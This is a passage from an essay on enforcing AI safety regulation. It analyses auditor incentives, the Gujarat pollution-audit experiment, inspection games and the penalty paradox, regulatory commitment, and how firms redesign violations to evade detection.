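A more direct test would be to plant faults. The government could arrange for a company to give its auditor a model with a hidden defect, or a set of records with a safety test missing, and see whether the auditor reports it. Auditors would then have something to find even in a perfectly safe industry. A weak auditor with always safe clients could no longer be sure of keeping its payment, which would remove the reason to relax in the bottom row of the first table. Planted faults would also make bounties workable, if the government paid for finding them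 as well as real faults. The main difficulty would be making planted faults realistic enough that auditors couldn't recognise them. Otherwise, an auditor could learn to find the planted faults and nothing else.

Accountants have debated for decades who should check auditors' work. In the United States, accounting firms reviewed each other's audits until the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 moved audits of public companies towards inspection by an independent board. *Audit the Auditors* (Gao, Lu and Yang, 2026) compares idealised versions of the two systems. In one, an overseer without inside knowledge decides in advance how much to check, while in the other, an expert decides after getting a hint about whether the audit was bad.

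Auditors work harder when a fixed amount of checking is set in advance because they know it is coming. In the model, an auditor's effort rises in proportion to the probability of a check and to what the auditor loses if the check exposes a failure. Leaving the checks to an expert's judgment also makes auditors work harder, and it directs checks to where they are most useful. Gao and colleagues find that expert judgment works better than a fixed amount only if the expert's hints are informative enough, and that the case for fixing the amount is stronger when checks are expensive. Checking an AI audit would be expensive, and few overseers could yet recognise a bad audit from its paperwork, so a fixed programme of checks looks like the safer start.

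### Would public inspectors do better?

If a government has to monitor AI companies anyway, it could audit them itself. Bova tested this by assuming that a public inspector always invests in quality and catches 60 percent of unsafe companies. Unsafe conduct then disappeared from the dilemma zone. Private auditors never eliminated it there because they periodically slackened their effort.

Outside the zone, the public inspector did worse. At a disaster risk of 0.2 and a speed advantage of 1.5, two unsafe companies earn 60 each if nobody audits them. A detection rate of 0.6 isn't enough to make them safe, but it slows the ones that get caught, so each company earns only about 44. Private auditors would give up here because they lose money on clients they can't deter, and the companies would go on earning 60. Bova counts it as a strength of private auditing that it stops where it isn't useful.

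This result again leaves out the public. In the same example, the inspector reduces the chance of a disaster from 20 percent to about 13 percent, because companies that get caught no longer risk causing one. That reduction could be well worth the lost earnings. Private auditors also give up whenever companies gain too much from cutting corners to be deterred, however large the danger to others.

The public inspector in the comparison is also unusually good, because it detects violations at the same rate as the best private auditors and its effort never drops. Real agencies have trouble hiring, as the AI Office's 36 evaluators suggest. In *Regulatory Markets*, the latest version of the proposal that inspired Bova's model, Hadfield and Clark (2026) argue that governments struggle to turn legal requirements into technical ones quickly enough. They also object to leaving technical standards to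 industry, because the standards involve choices about values that accountable public bodies should make. They propose regulatory markets to solve both problems. Bova sees private auditing and public regulation as complements, since vigilant incentives need a government that can monitor companies independently.

### Capture, and an experiment in Gujarat

An auditor may also fail because it is too close to the companies it audits, a problem known as regulatory capture. People qualified to audit advanced AI systems have often worked for the companies that build them, and may want to again. They may share the companies' view of which risks are serious. A company could also reward an auditor for a favourable report, and if being first to market is valuable enough, that reward could exceed anything the government offers. A captured auditor might be worse than none, because its approval would reassure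 people who would otherwise have acted.

Bova doesn't include capture in the model but argues that a market with many auditors would resist it better than a single agency, since a company would find it hard to win over most of them. That seems right if someone else assigns the auditor. If the company chooses, it needs only one lenient auditor, which is easier to find when there are more auditors.

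An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested what happens when companies can't choose their auditors. Since 1996, the state's most polluting factories have had to submit a yearly audit by an outside firm. The factories chose and paid these firms. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that an audit cost about 24,000 rupees on average, but a proper one at a typical textile factory would have cost around 40,000. Many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported.

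The researchers and the state's pollution regulator randomly moved 233 of 473 factories to a new system for 2009 and 2010. They randomly assigned auditors to these factories and paid them a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineering colleges repeated 20 percent of the auditors' readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeats. The more accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

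Under the old system, auditors falsely reported 29 percent of readings as within the legal limit, often placing them just below it. Under the new system, they were 80 percent less likely to do so. Some auditing firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly where the new rules applied, so the improvement didn't come from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

The factories reacted too, cutting their average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, which J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* puts at 28 percent. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. The regulator's penalties explain this pattern. It threatened to close a factory or ordered its power cut off in fewer than 10 percent of cases where pollution was just over the limit, but in more than 70 percent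 where pollution was over ten times the limit. So the factories that cleaned up were mostly those that honest audits now exposed to severe penalties. The regulator had also written to the factories about the change. Their response is close to what one would expect of conditional compliers.

The experiment supports part of the case for vigilant incentives. Auditors received most of their pay whatever they found, but lost some if a second measurement showed they were wrong. The penalty was much milder than in Bova's scheme, since the least accurate auditors still got 78 percent of the standard fee. Repeating one reading in five was apparently enough to worry them, perhaps because an auditor who made up many readings was likely to be caught eventually. If an auditor made up ten readings, the colleges had an 89 percent chance of repeating at least one of them.

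But nobody tried bounties in Gujarat, so the experiment can't show that vigilant incentives are better. The researchers also introduced the changes together. They think most of the changes depended on each other, since higher pay without checks would have given auditors more money for the same false reports. Pay for accuracy may have had a separate effect, because the pollution that auditors reported rose sharply when it began. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate, under strong assumptions, that the reform cost about $1,300 per factory and brought benefits of about $7,300.

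Gujarat had enough auditors to assign them at random (34 to 42 firms, depending on the year), and a second team could measure the same chimney or drain with the same standard method. AI auditing mostly lacks both advantages. Repeating an AI audit would require access to the same version of the model, and two competent teams might still disagree about whether it was safe. An AI auditor may also need months to understand a company's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where auditors have to get to know a client, as in finance, but this gives auditor and client more time to become friendly. Even in Gujarat, they warned that the effect might fade if auditors eventually began to collude with the colleges that checked them.

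## What happens when the regulator cannot promise to inspect?

In Gujarat, the engineering colleges repeated a fifth of the auditors' readings because the researchers had fixed that share in advance. Few regulators commit themselves this way. An agency can plan a year of inspections and then cut them partway through, because money is short or because the last ten visits found nothing. A company that foresees this will care less about the plan than about what the agency will want to do when inspections are due.

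Game theorists model this problem as an inspection game, in which an inspector chooses whether to inspect, a firm chooses whether to violate a rule, and neither sees the other's choice first. Companies in Bova's model saw the auditor's quality before they acted, but a conditional complier in the inspection game can only go by how likely it thinks an inspection is.

### Why no pair of fixed choices lasts

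Suppose, with invented figures, that a firm gains 4 by violating a safety rule and loses 10 if it is caught. The regulator loses 1 for each inspection and gains 5 for each violation it catches. An inspection always finds a violation if there is one.

| The firm | Regulator inspects | Regulator doesn't inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Violates | Firm −6, regulator 4 | Firm 4, regulator 0 |
| Complies | Firm 0, regulator −1 | Firm 0, regulator 0 |

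In every cell, one side would do better by switching. If the regulator always inspects, the firm complies. The inspections then find nothing, so the regulator stops paying for them, the firm starts violating, and the regulator has a reason to inspect again.

In the only equilibrium, both sides are unpredictable. If the regulator inspects with probability q, violating earns the firm 4 − 10q on average, which is zero at an inspection rate of 0.4. If the firm violates with probability v, inspecting earns the regulator 5v − 1 on average, which is zero at a violation rate of 0.2. At these two rates neither side can gain by changing, which game theorists call a mixed equilibrium. If firms differ slightly in what they gain from violating, a rate of 0.2 can mean that one firm in five violates, without any firm choosing at random.

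### Why a higher penalty may not reduce violations

If the penalty doubles to 20, the firm is indifferent when 4 − 20q is zero, so the inspection rate falls by half, to 0.2. The regulator's payoffs haven't changed, so the violation rate stays at 0.2.

This result comes from Tsebelis (1989), *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis*. Tsebelis accepts that a higher penalty may well deter people at first, but the police then notice that they are catching fewer offenders and patrol less, so violations rise again. He argues that economists in Becker's tradition miss this second step because they treat the chance of getting caught like the chance of rain, which doesn't depend on how many people carry umbrellas. Inspections may become rarer as more firms comply. He applies the argument to regulated industries too.

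The same formulas show what other changes would do.

| Change | Inspection rate | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Penalty rises from 10 to 20 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Firm's gain from violating falls from 4 to 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Value of a catch to the regulator rises from 5 to 10 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Cost of an inspection falls from 1 to 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

The third row shows that, in this game, subsidising safety tests reduces how often the regulator inspects but not how often AI companies violate the rules. Tsebelis concludes that reducing violations requires changing the payoffs of whoever does the monitoring.

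The paradox applies only where the regulator could already deter the firm. With a penalty of 3, the firm would violate even if it were certain of getting caught, and raising the penalty to 10 would cut the violation rate from 100 to 20 percent. A shortage of inspectors has a similar effect. If the regulator has staff for an inspection rate of only 0.3, a penalty of 10 deters no one. A penalty of 20 lowers the inspection rate needed to deter firms to 0.2, which the regulator can manage, and violations again fall to 20 percent. The EU's AI Office has about one evaluator per company, so it may well be in this position, and higher fines could still help.

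It is also doubtful that the two sides would settle at these rates. Tsebelis argues that even short-sighted players, who switch to whatever worked better last time, would end up there. Agarwal and colleagues study much the same game between the AI solver and auditor described earlier. They too find that the solver's penalty affects only the audit rate in equilibrium, but that players who learn gradually do not in general converge to that equilibrium. An industry might therefore go through repeated cycles of crackdown and neglect.

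### What people did in the laboratory

In *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, Rauhut and Junker (2009) tested the paradox with 196 people at the University of Leipzig. Participants first earned money in a quiz. Half of them could then steal from one another, gaining 5 points while the victim lost 10. Each of the others could pay 5 points to inspect one potential thief and received 10 for catching a theft. The fine was 6 points for 15 rounds and 25 points for the other 15, and about half the participants faced the higher fine first.

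In theory, the higher fine should have cut inspections from 83 to 20 percent and left thefts at 50 percent. According to slides that Rauhut presented in 2006, thefts fell by 21 percentage points and inspections by only 15, far less than predicted. Because inspectors still inspected far more than 20 percent of the time, stealing under the higher fine lost money on average, and participants were right to do less of it.

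The pay rates may have contributed. According to the slides, a point was worth 10 cents to a potential thief but only 2 cents to an inspector, so the inspectors had less reason to think hard. Rauhut (2009) also found in *Higher Punishment, Less Control?* that people learn only slowly in this game.

A later experiment with 200 people raised the inspectors' rewards instead. Rauhut (2015), in *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?*, reports that thefts fell, as the theory predicts, but that inspections rose, which the theory does not predict. People seem to respond to their own incentives as well as to what they expect the other side to do.

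The stakes in Leipzig were small, as in the online race experiment, but real regulators may well adjust as slowly as the inspectors there did, because an agency that sets its budget once a year can't cut inspections as soon as firms start to comply. A higher fine would then deter violations until the next few budgets reduced inspections in response, so the paradox is best read as a warning about the years after that.

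*Opening the Black Box* (Friehe, Hippel and Langenbach, 2026) reports an experiment with 675 people that points to another weakness in the theory. One member of each group of three could take 1,500 points meant for the German Red Cross. Another member, the enforcer, had chosen the chance of detection, at a cost, from five levels between 25 and 85 percent. The person who could take the points knew the fine but not that chance. When a participant had deliberately set the fine, enforcers chose more monitoring at higher fines, the opposite of what Tsebelis would expect. When a computer had drawn the fine at random, the link disappeared. Enforcers received no money for catching anyone, so their motives differed from those in the inspection game.

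The potential takers did not foresee any of this. On average, they expected about the same monitoring at every fine. About a third thought a higher fine meant more monitoring, and nearly as many thought it meant less. A company may be just as unsure how a new maximum fine affects its chances of being inspected, unless the regulator shows the company.

### What a promise changes

Commitment is a regulator's ability to fix an inspection policy in advance and keep to it. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) calls this leadership, because the inspector moves first by announcing a strategy.

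Suppose the regulator in the example binds itself to inspect 41 percent of the time. Violating now earns the firm 4 − 4.1, or −0.1, so it always complies. The regulator spends 0.41 per period on inspections instead of 0.40, and violations fall from 20 percent to none. A higher penalty also becomes useful. With a penalty of 20, the regulator can deter all violations by promising to inspect 21 percent of the time, which costs about half as much.

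Tsebelis argues that the original rates hold even if the police move first, because once they had stopped all violations they would want to patrol less. That is true if the police can change their minds, but a binding promise prevents them from doing so.

Keeping the promise is unpleasant because every inspection costs 1 and finds nothing. A regulator that counts only its catches and its costs averages 0 without the promise and −0.41 with it. In the example, it would gain from the promise only if it also cared about the harm from violations and that harm exceeded 2.05 per violation. The harm from a dangerous AI system could be far greater, so a conscientious regulator should want to make the promise. Keeping it becomes difficult after several quiet years, when the finance ministry questions the need for inspectors.

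A law can require inspections instead of leaving them to the regulator's discretion. The US Mine Act of 1977 requires federal inspectors to examine every underground mine in full at least four times a year, whatever its safety record. The yearly outside audits in the Illinois law will have a similar effect. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, does not require the AI Office to carry out a set number of model tests.

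An agency with a protected budget saves little by skipping inspections, because it can't spend the money on anything else. Lowering the cost of an inspection from 1 to 0.1 would bring the violation rate down to 2 percent, even if the agency couldn't promise to inspect. The AI Office's proposed new posts have no such protection, so companies can see that its future effort is still open to negotiation.

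Governments can also delegate inspections to a body that has its own reasons to carry them out, for instance because its managers are judged on the number of visits completed. This resembles paying auditors whether or not they catch anyone. The danger is that inspectors will rush. If a hurried visit finds only half of all violations, the regulator needs an inspection rate above 80 percent to get the same deterrence.

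Without any of these arrangements, a regulator has to rely on its reputation. Shimshack and Ward (2002) suggest that it may gain credibility with all firms by punishing one. Because there are only a handful of leading AI developers, a regulator will rarely have the chance to do this, and backing down once in public could do lasting damage to its credibility.

A promise to inspect at a fixed rate can fail when conditions change. If competition intensifies and the firm's gain from violating rises from 4 to 5, the inspection rate needed to deter it rises to 50 percent. Under a regulator bound to 41 percent, violations then jump from zero to 100 percent, whereas a regulator that had made no promise would raise its inspection rate to 50 percent and hold violations at 20 percent. In AI, the value of a month's lead can change with a rival's announcement, so the promised rate needs to be well above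 the current minimum. A promise of 60 percent would deter violations until the gain reached 6.

Leshem and Tabbach's *Commitment versus flexibility in enforcement games* examines cases in which enforcement can still repair the harm from a violation. The enforcer can either commit to a level of enforcement in advance or wait and match its effort to the violations it sees. Waiting makes some sense for a faulty chatbot, which the company can withdraw and fix, but much less for stolen model weights, which nobody can recall.

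### Enforcement that responds to past conduct

So far, we have treated each round separately. In *Crime and Punishment: Are One-Shot, Two-Person Games Enough?* (Bianco, Ordeshook and Tsebelis, 1990), Bianco objects that the game should be repeated. Regulators and companies do deal with each other repeatedly, so a regulator can make its future treatment of a company depend on how the company behaves now.

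John Scholz proposed in 1984 that agencies should begin by cooperating. As long as a firm complies in good faith, the agency overlooks small technical faults. If the firm evades the rules, the agency enforces them strictly until the firm complies again. Both sides do better this way than when the firm always evades and the agency always enforces strictly. Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite developed the idea in their 1992 book *Responsive Regulation*, which arranges enforcement as a pyramid. The regulator starts with persuasion and moves up through warnings and fines to criminal penalties and the loss of a licence. It should seldom need the harshest penalties, provided firms believe it would use them.

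Under escalating penalties, a conditional complier that lapses risks worse treatment later as well as a fine today. The threat works if the regulator discovers lapses and the company expects to be around long enough to suffer the consequences. It fails if the harshest penalty isn't credible. A government that runs its hospitals or its army on a company's models may hesitate to ban them, and the company will know this.

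In 1988, Winston Harrington proposed a more exact scheme to explain why firms often comply even though inspections are rare. The regulator divides firms into two groups and varies how often it inspects and how heavily it fines each group (Cason and Gangadharan, 2006, *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*). Firms move between the groups according to what inspectors find.

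In this example, the gain from a violation is still 4 and the penalty is still 10. The regulator inspects ordinary firms 10 percent of the time and firms in a target group 30 percent. A firm enters the target group when an inspector finds a violation, and each clean inspection after that gives it a one-in-four chance of leaving. Both inspection rates are below the break-even rate of 40 percent, so a firm that thought only about the present would always violate. Violating earns it an average of 3 per period in the ordinary group but only 1 in the target group.

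A patient firm does best to violate in the ordinary group and comply in the target group so that it can leave the target group. It then complies 57 percent of the time. The average inspection rate is only about 21 percent, which would deter nobody if the regulator spread its inspections evenly.

But the firm never complies in the ordinary group. If it is caught, it pays the fine and at worst has to comply for a while, which costs it no more than complying all along. To deter the first violation, the regulator would have to burden firms in the target group even when they comply, such as by delaying their product releases during inspections. In this example, the delay would have to cost the firm more than 2.25 per period.

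The scheme also works only if the firm is patient. If each period has more than about a 5 percent chance of being the last, the firm violates in the target group too. A developer that expects the race to end within a few years might well be too impatient to comply, especially if inspections come only once or twice a year.

The commitment problem arises here too. The regulator has to inspect mainly the target firms, which are complying, and rarely the ordinary firms, which are not. If it were free to inspect wherever it expected to find violations, it would focus on the ordinary firms instead, and the target firms would have no reason to comply.

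In *Targeting Enforcement to Improve Compliance with Environmental Regulations*, Friesen (2001) found a version of Harrington's scheme that needs fewer inspections. The regulator moves firms into the target group at random and lets them out only after a clean inspection. In the example, the regulator could stop inspecting firms outside the target group and carry out a fifth fewer inspections overall, with no loss of compliance. But when Cason and Gangadharan tested Harrington's scheme in the laboratory, participants' compliance changed less sharply than the theory predicts.

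Some evidence also weighs against saving the harshest treatment for repeat offenders. Shimshack and Ward (2018) estimated from US water pollution cases that an extra sanction deters ten times as many violations when regulators direct it at firms that seldom violate. The main reason is that these firms rarely break the rules, so the regulator can maintain the threat while rarely having to carry it out. They aren't much more afraid of punishment than other firms. An AI regulator that always let a company with a clean record off with a warning would lose this extra deterrence.

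### An audit game for deleted data

*Governing AI Forgetting* (Lin, Ding and colleagues, 2026) applies the inspection game to machine unlearning, the removal of particular data's influence from a trained AI model without retraining it from scratch. European and Chinese law lets people demand that companies delete their personal data. But thorough unlearning makes a model less accurate, which gives companies a motive to do it badly, and they have the opportunity because outsiders can't easily tell whether it has been done.

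The company chooses how much influence the data keep, measured by a number ε. At zero no trace remains, and higher values mean sloppier deletion. The auditor chooses how many tests to run, m, and fails the company if any test detects leftover data. In the simplified version, the chance of failing is

1 − e^(−mε),

so more tests and sloppier deletion both make failure likelier. A company that fails pays a fine and has to repeat the deletion to a set standard. The auditor cares about how thorough the deletion is, but also about its surplus, which is the fines it collects minus the cost of testing.

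Suppose people have asked the company to delete 5 percent of its training data. With the other values from Lin and colleagues' simulations, their equations give these results.

| | Fine of 10, no promise | Fine of 20, no promise | Fine of 20, auditor announces its tests first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of tests (average) | 3.5 | 7.4 | 4.6 |
| Leftover influence, ε | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Chance of failing the audit | 50% | 64% | 53% |

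The first two columns contradict the penalty paradox. Doubling the fine roughly doubles the number of tests and makes deletion more thorough, because a higher fine changes the auditor's payoffs as well as the company's. This auditor values the fines as income, whereas the police in Tsebelis's game gain nothing from the penalty on the firm.

The last column shows a regulator using commitment to inspect less. Without commitment, the regulator takes the company's conduct as given and keeps testing as long as another test increases its surplus. If it can commit to a number of tests in advance, it chooses fewer and accepts sloppier deletion. Its surplus rises from about 5.5 to 6.1, and the company is better off too. Lin and colleagues call this a win-win, but the people whose data stay in the model lose. The regulator does take their interest into account, but in this example it would use commitment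 to test more only if it gave that interest more than about 52 times as much weight as its surplus. Commitment therefore protects the public only if the regulator cares enough about safety.

The numbers have little bearing on large AI systems, because the simulations use a model with 7,850 parameters that recognises handwritten digits. The auditor in the game is also very strict. In the middle column, a company that had already met the standard for repeat deletions would still fail 52 percent of the time.

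When the fine is high and deletion requests are already numerous, Lin and colleagues find that further requests lead the auditor to run fewer tests, because companies delete less thoroughly and are easier to catch. With a fine of 20, raising the share of deleted data from 5 to 25 percent reduces the number of tests from 7.4 to 7.1, while the chance of failing the audit rises from 64 to 72 percent. A company that complies only when it sees enforcement, and judges enforcement by the number of tests, would conclude that enforcement had weakened even though its risk of being caught had risen.

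## Can weak enforcement be worse than none?

A regulator that keeps its promises can still be ineffective. It may catch too few violations to change what companies do, or it may reliably enforce a standard so low that meeting it makes nobody safer. More inspectors would help with the first problem but not the second.

### Catching the same firm again and again

In most inspection games, a firm that gets caught pays a fine and the round ends. *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring* (Jin, Sokol and Wagman, 2026) lets the firm respond. The regulator first commits to a detection technology, then the firm decides whether to do something harmful. If the regulator catches and punishes it, the firm can stop or pay to redesign the violation so that the regulator has to find it again. For instance, an AI developer caught skipping a safety test might start running a superficial test that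 looks much like the real one.

The model caps penalties, as the EU does with its fines, and has three possible outcomes. Under full compliance, the firm never violates the rule. Under "harm until recognition", it violates the rule until the regulator recognises the violation, and then stops. Under "persistent redesign", it treats each penalty as a cost of doing business and comes back with a new version of the violation.

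A simplified example with invented figures shows what separates them. Suppose a violation earns a firm $3 million a month, the fine is $12 million, and a redesign costs $8 million and takes no time. If the regulator has a probability d of finding the current version each month, that version lasts 1/d months on average and earns $3/d million. The firm starts violating if that is more than the $12 million fine, which means a detection rate below 25 percent a month. Once caught, it redesigns if the new version would earn more than $20 million, the fine plus the redesign, which means a detection rate below 15 percent.

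| Monthly detection rate | What the firm does | How long the harm lasts | Cases among 30 such firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Redesigns every time | Indefinitely | 18 a year |
| 10% | Redesigns every time | Indefinitely | 36 a year |
| 16% | Stops once caught | About 6 months | 30 in total |
| 26% | Never starts | No harm | None |

Going from 5 to 10 percent doubles the regulator's work without reducing the harm. The public is then worse off than with no enforcement, because it suffers the same harm and also pays for the inspectors. The workload is heaviest just below the threshold, with about 50 cases a year at 14 percent. A regulator with enough staff for only 36 cases a year would therefore be stuck at 10 percent, however good its software was at spotting violations. Jin and colleagues call this congestion. In the example, a temporary increase in staff could overcome it, because few cases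 remain once firms stop reoffending, but the regulator would still need to be able to find new ones.

If AI cuts the cost of a redesign from $8 million to $2 million, the threshold rises from 15 to 21 percent, and a regulator that was succeeding at 16 percent starts to fail. Jin and colleagues find the same effect in their model. But AI may also make compliance cheaper. O'Keefe and Frazier (2026), in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, expect future systems to do many compliance tasks cheaply and on their own. If that cut the monthly gain from violating from $3 million to $2 million, the threshold would fall back to 14 percent. Cheaper compliance would help less in a race between AI developers, where most of the gain from skipping safety comes from getting ahead, unless automation also made the safety work faster.

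False alarms add to the congestion when people have to review what the software flags. Suppose a tool scans 1,000 product updates a month, 20 of which hide violations, and the staff can review 30 alerts. If the tool flags 16 of the violations and 49 innocent updates, staff who pick alerts at random will find about seven violations. With a more sensitive tool that flags 19 violations and 147 innocent updates, they would find three or four. They would do best with a tool that flags only 14 violations and 10 innocent updates, because they could review every alert and find all 14. Jin and colleagues conclude that when reviewers are scarce, the false alarm rate matters as much as the intensity of detection.

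Regulators have already begun to use such tools. According to ACUS (2024), a US federal body that studies how agencies work, the Securities and Exchange Commission uses machine learning to identify suspicious filings and insider trading, while the EPA was experimenting with automated targeting of inspections. *Computational Antitrust*, a survey of 25 competition agencies, found that the most common specific use was detecting rigged bids. An agency that pays for the software but not for reviewers may be making the kind of partial investment that is harmful in the model.

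### Do firms really adapt like this?

Jin and colleagues offer a theory, but there is less evidence from the field. *Slippery Fish* (2021) reports a randomised trial in Chile in which researchers audited vendors who sold fish illegally and sent mystery shoppers to track them daily. Frequent audits were less effective because the vendors learned to exploit loopholes. In the United States, however, more frequent air-quality sampling seemed to shrink the gap between monitored and unmonitored days. One possible reason for the difference is that vendors can find new ways to hide fish, while a county can't hide the particles in its air.

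In *What I'm Interested in is Something that Violates the Law* (2026), an interview study about deceptive website designs, some regulators and campaign groups said they kept checking a service after it had made the changes they asked for. One campaigner feared that "maybe in one year they put back what they had before".

*Adaptive Antitrust Agency Enforcement and the Use of AI* applies the redesign model to competition law, where a firm might keep altering its pricing software while its prices stay too high. It distinguishes detection from recognition and argues that enforcement depends on how quickly an agency learns new patterns of conduct. For AI safety, this is another reason to prefer technical audits to paperwork checks, because an auditor who can tell that a test is superficial will recognise it as the old violation in a new form.

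Some violations are also hard to redesign. A company that leaves its model weights unsecured can't easily find a form of that violation that an expert would have to discover from scratch. This model of enforcement is most worrying for rules about how an AI product behaves, because a developer can change that behavior in a day.

Treating a redesign as a repeat offence would make it less attractive. In the example, doubling the fine to $24 million after the first catch lowers the threshold for stopping redesigns from 15 to about 9 percent. The EPA already punishes repeat violators of air pollution rules more heavily, and Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer, in *Escalation of Scrutiny*, estimate that ending this practice would raise pollution damages by 164 percent. But a regulator can escalate only if it can show that the new conduct is a version of the old, and a firm designing for evasion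 would try to make that hard to show.

### A low standard on the wrong company

Weak rules can reduce safety even if every firm obeys them. Many AI products pass through at least two companies, one that makes a general-purpose model and another that adapts it, for example to summarise doctors' notes. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025, later published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*) examines what happens when a regulator sets a minimum level of safety for one or both companies.

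In the simplest version of their model, the maker first brings the product to some level of safety, and the adapter can then add more. Each company pays the square of the safety it adds, so each further improvement costs more than the last. Because customers value safety, the product earns revenue equal to its final level of safety, which the two companies split equally.

Without a rule, each company adds 0.25 and the product reaches 0.50. The table compares this with two low minimums that apply only to the adapter and two higher minimums that apply to both companies.

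| Minimum safety level | Maker adds | Adapter adds | Final safety | Maker's profit | Adapter's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.49 for the adapter | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 0.38 for the adapter | 0 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.190 | 0.046 |
| 0.50 for the maker, 1.00 for the adapter | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

A minimum of 0.49 makes the product less safe, because it is below the level the product had already reached. The maker now knows that the adapter has to reach 0.49 regardless, so it stops spending on safety and leaves that spending to the adapter. The adapter still makes a tiny profit and stays in business, but has no reason to go beyond the minimum. The product loses a little safety when the minimum is 0.49 and about a quarter of its safety when it is 0.38. If the minimum is below 0.375, the maker prefers to carry on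 as before and the rule has no effect.

The effect is fairly robust within the model. Laufer and colleagues found that it persisted when the companies could negotiate how to split the revenue. They also proved that it occurs in a version with both safety and performance, as long as costs rise in a similar way and both companies would invest in both qualities without a rule. It never occurs when the rule applies only to the maker, or when the minimum is above the level the market would have reached by itself.

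The last row of the table is more encouraging, because both companies earn more than they did without regulation. A voluntary agreement couldn't have achieved this. If the maker had added 0.50 voluntarily, the adapter would have earned more by adding only 0.25, leaving the maker with a profit of 0.125, less than it started with. An enforced rule lets each company rely on the other to do its part, which gives even selfish companies another reason to ask for regulation.

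The model assumes strict penalties for falling below the minimum, which the adapter always meets. The maker breaks no rule when it cuts its spending, so none of this is conditional compliance, and a higher detection rate would change nothing. The remedy is to raise the minimum or extend it to the maker.

In this extension of the model, however, unreliable enforcement could make the product less safe if the maker wrongly expects the rule to be enforced. Suppose the maker expects the adapter to meet the 0.49 minimum and so adds nothing, but the adapter sees that nobody is checking and adds only the 0.25 that is in its own interest. The product then ends up at 0.25, half as safe as with no rule. If the maker had also known that nobody was checking, it would have added its usual 0.25 and the product would have reached 0.50.

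Laufer cautions in *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* (Fast Company Middle East) that the model doesn't measure any existing law or show whether audits, liability or taxes would work best. The EU's AI Act places duties on both developers and adapters, and the US state laws discussed earlier are aimed mainly at large developers, so neither approach matches the adapter-only rule that does worst in the model. The danger seems greater for rules on particular uses, such as medicine or finance, if they leave out the developer of the underlying AI model.

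### How much does a little more enforcement achieve?

Conditional compliance produces a threshold even if firms can't redesign their violations. In the race example, the threshold against a safe rival was a detection rate of about 0.41, and increases in enforcement that stayed below it changed nothing.

This sharp step depends on companies being alike. The next table gives the share of companies that would be safe in three imaginary industries. The average switching point is 0.41 in all three, but in two of them the switching points are spread evenly over a range.

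| Detection rate | All at 0.41 | Spread from 0.31 to 0.51 | Spread from 0.01 to 0.81 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0% | 0% | 11% |
| 0.30 | 0% | 0% | 36% |
| 0.40 | 0% | 45% | 49% |
| 0.50 | 100% | 95% | 61% |
| 0.70 | 100% | 100% | 86% |

The most varied industry has no clear threshold. Each increase in the detection rate makes a few more companies safe, but even a rate of 0.70 leaves some unsafe. The American paper mills described earlier look more like this case, since both cleaner and dirtier mills cut their pollution after a neighbour was fined.

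AI developers surely differ too, in how much they gain from speed and how much they fear a disaster. But only a handful are at the frontier. If there are five, a modest budget increase may fall between two of their switching points and change nothing, even though the points vary widely. Each company also has many safety measures to consider, and the less burdensome ones have lower switching points. As enforcement grows, a regulator might see steady progress on documents and minor precautions while companies still skip the measures that delay a release.

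How a regulator should spend a small budget depends on which of these industries it faces. Suppose it oversees ten companies and can afford a detection rate of 0.20 at all of them or 0.50 at four. If every company has a switching point of 0.41, covering all ten makes none of them safe, while concentrating on four makes those four safe. In the most varied industry, either plan would make two or three companies safe on average. Concentrating on a few companies also puts them at a disadvantage against rivals that nobody is watching, which these figures don't include. It may be better to check one important duty, such as the security of model weights, thoroughly at every company than to check every duty badly.

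Companies also affect each other's switching points, which can bring back the sharp step. The companies described earlier that have some motives of their own for safety need a detection rate of 0.225 to behave safely if their rival is safe, but 0.36 if it is unsafe. At a rate of 0.30, two safe companies therefore remain safe and two unsafe ones remain unsafe. A regulator starting with no enforcement would have to raise the rate above 0.36 before conduct improved, but could then lower it somewhat without losing the gain, as long as it stayed above 0.225. If the rate fell below that, returning it to 0.30 would not be enough to make the companies safe again.

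## What should a company know about an inspection in advance?

The examples so far have mostly used the same detection rate every day. A company that knows the date of its next inspection faces a high detection rate on that day and almost none on the others. In the inspection game described earlier, the firm gained 4 from a violation and lost 10 if caught. If a regulator inspects on 41 days out of 100 and keeps the dates secret, a firm that violates on any day loses more than it gains on average. If the firm learns the dates, it complies on those 41 days and violates on the other 59, even though the number of inspections is the same.

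Secrecy can go too far, though, because a company that complies conditionally responds to the enforcement it sees. A regulator that hid its staff, tools and past results as well as its inspection dates would deter few companies until it had caught one. A company should be able to see how often inspectors come, how skilled they are and what happens to violators, but not which day they will come or exactly what they will test. The US Mine Act, for example, requires inspections every year but forbids advance notice of them.

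Keeping inspection dates secret makes the regulator harder to check. To an outsider, a year of secret inspections that found nothing looks the same as a year without inspections. The regulator could choose its dates at random in January, leave a sealed list with a court and have it opened in December, which would show whether it had kept its promise to inspect. It could also publish test questions it no longer uses, so companies can judge how good its testers are.

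### Five kinds of inspection

| Inspection | What the company knows | Best suited to | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | The date, and often the topic | Long technical tests that need the company's help | The company can prepare |
| Periodic | The interval between visits | Conditions that change slowly | The company is safe from a visit in between |
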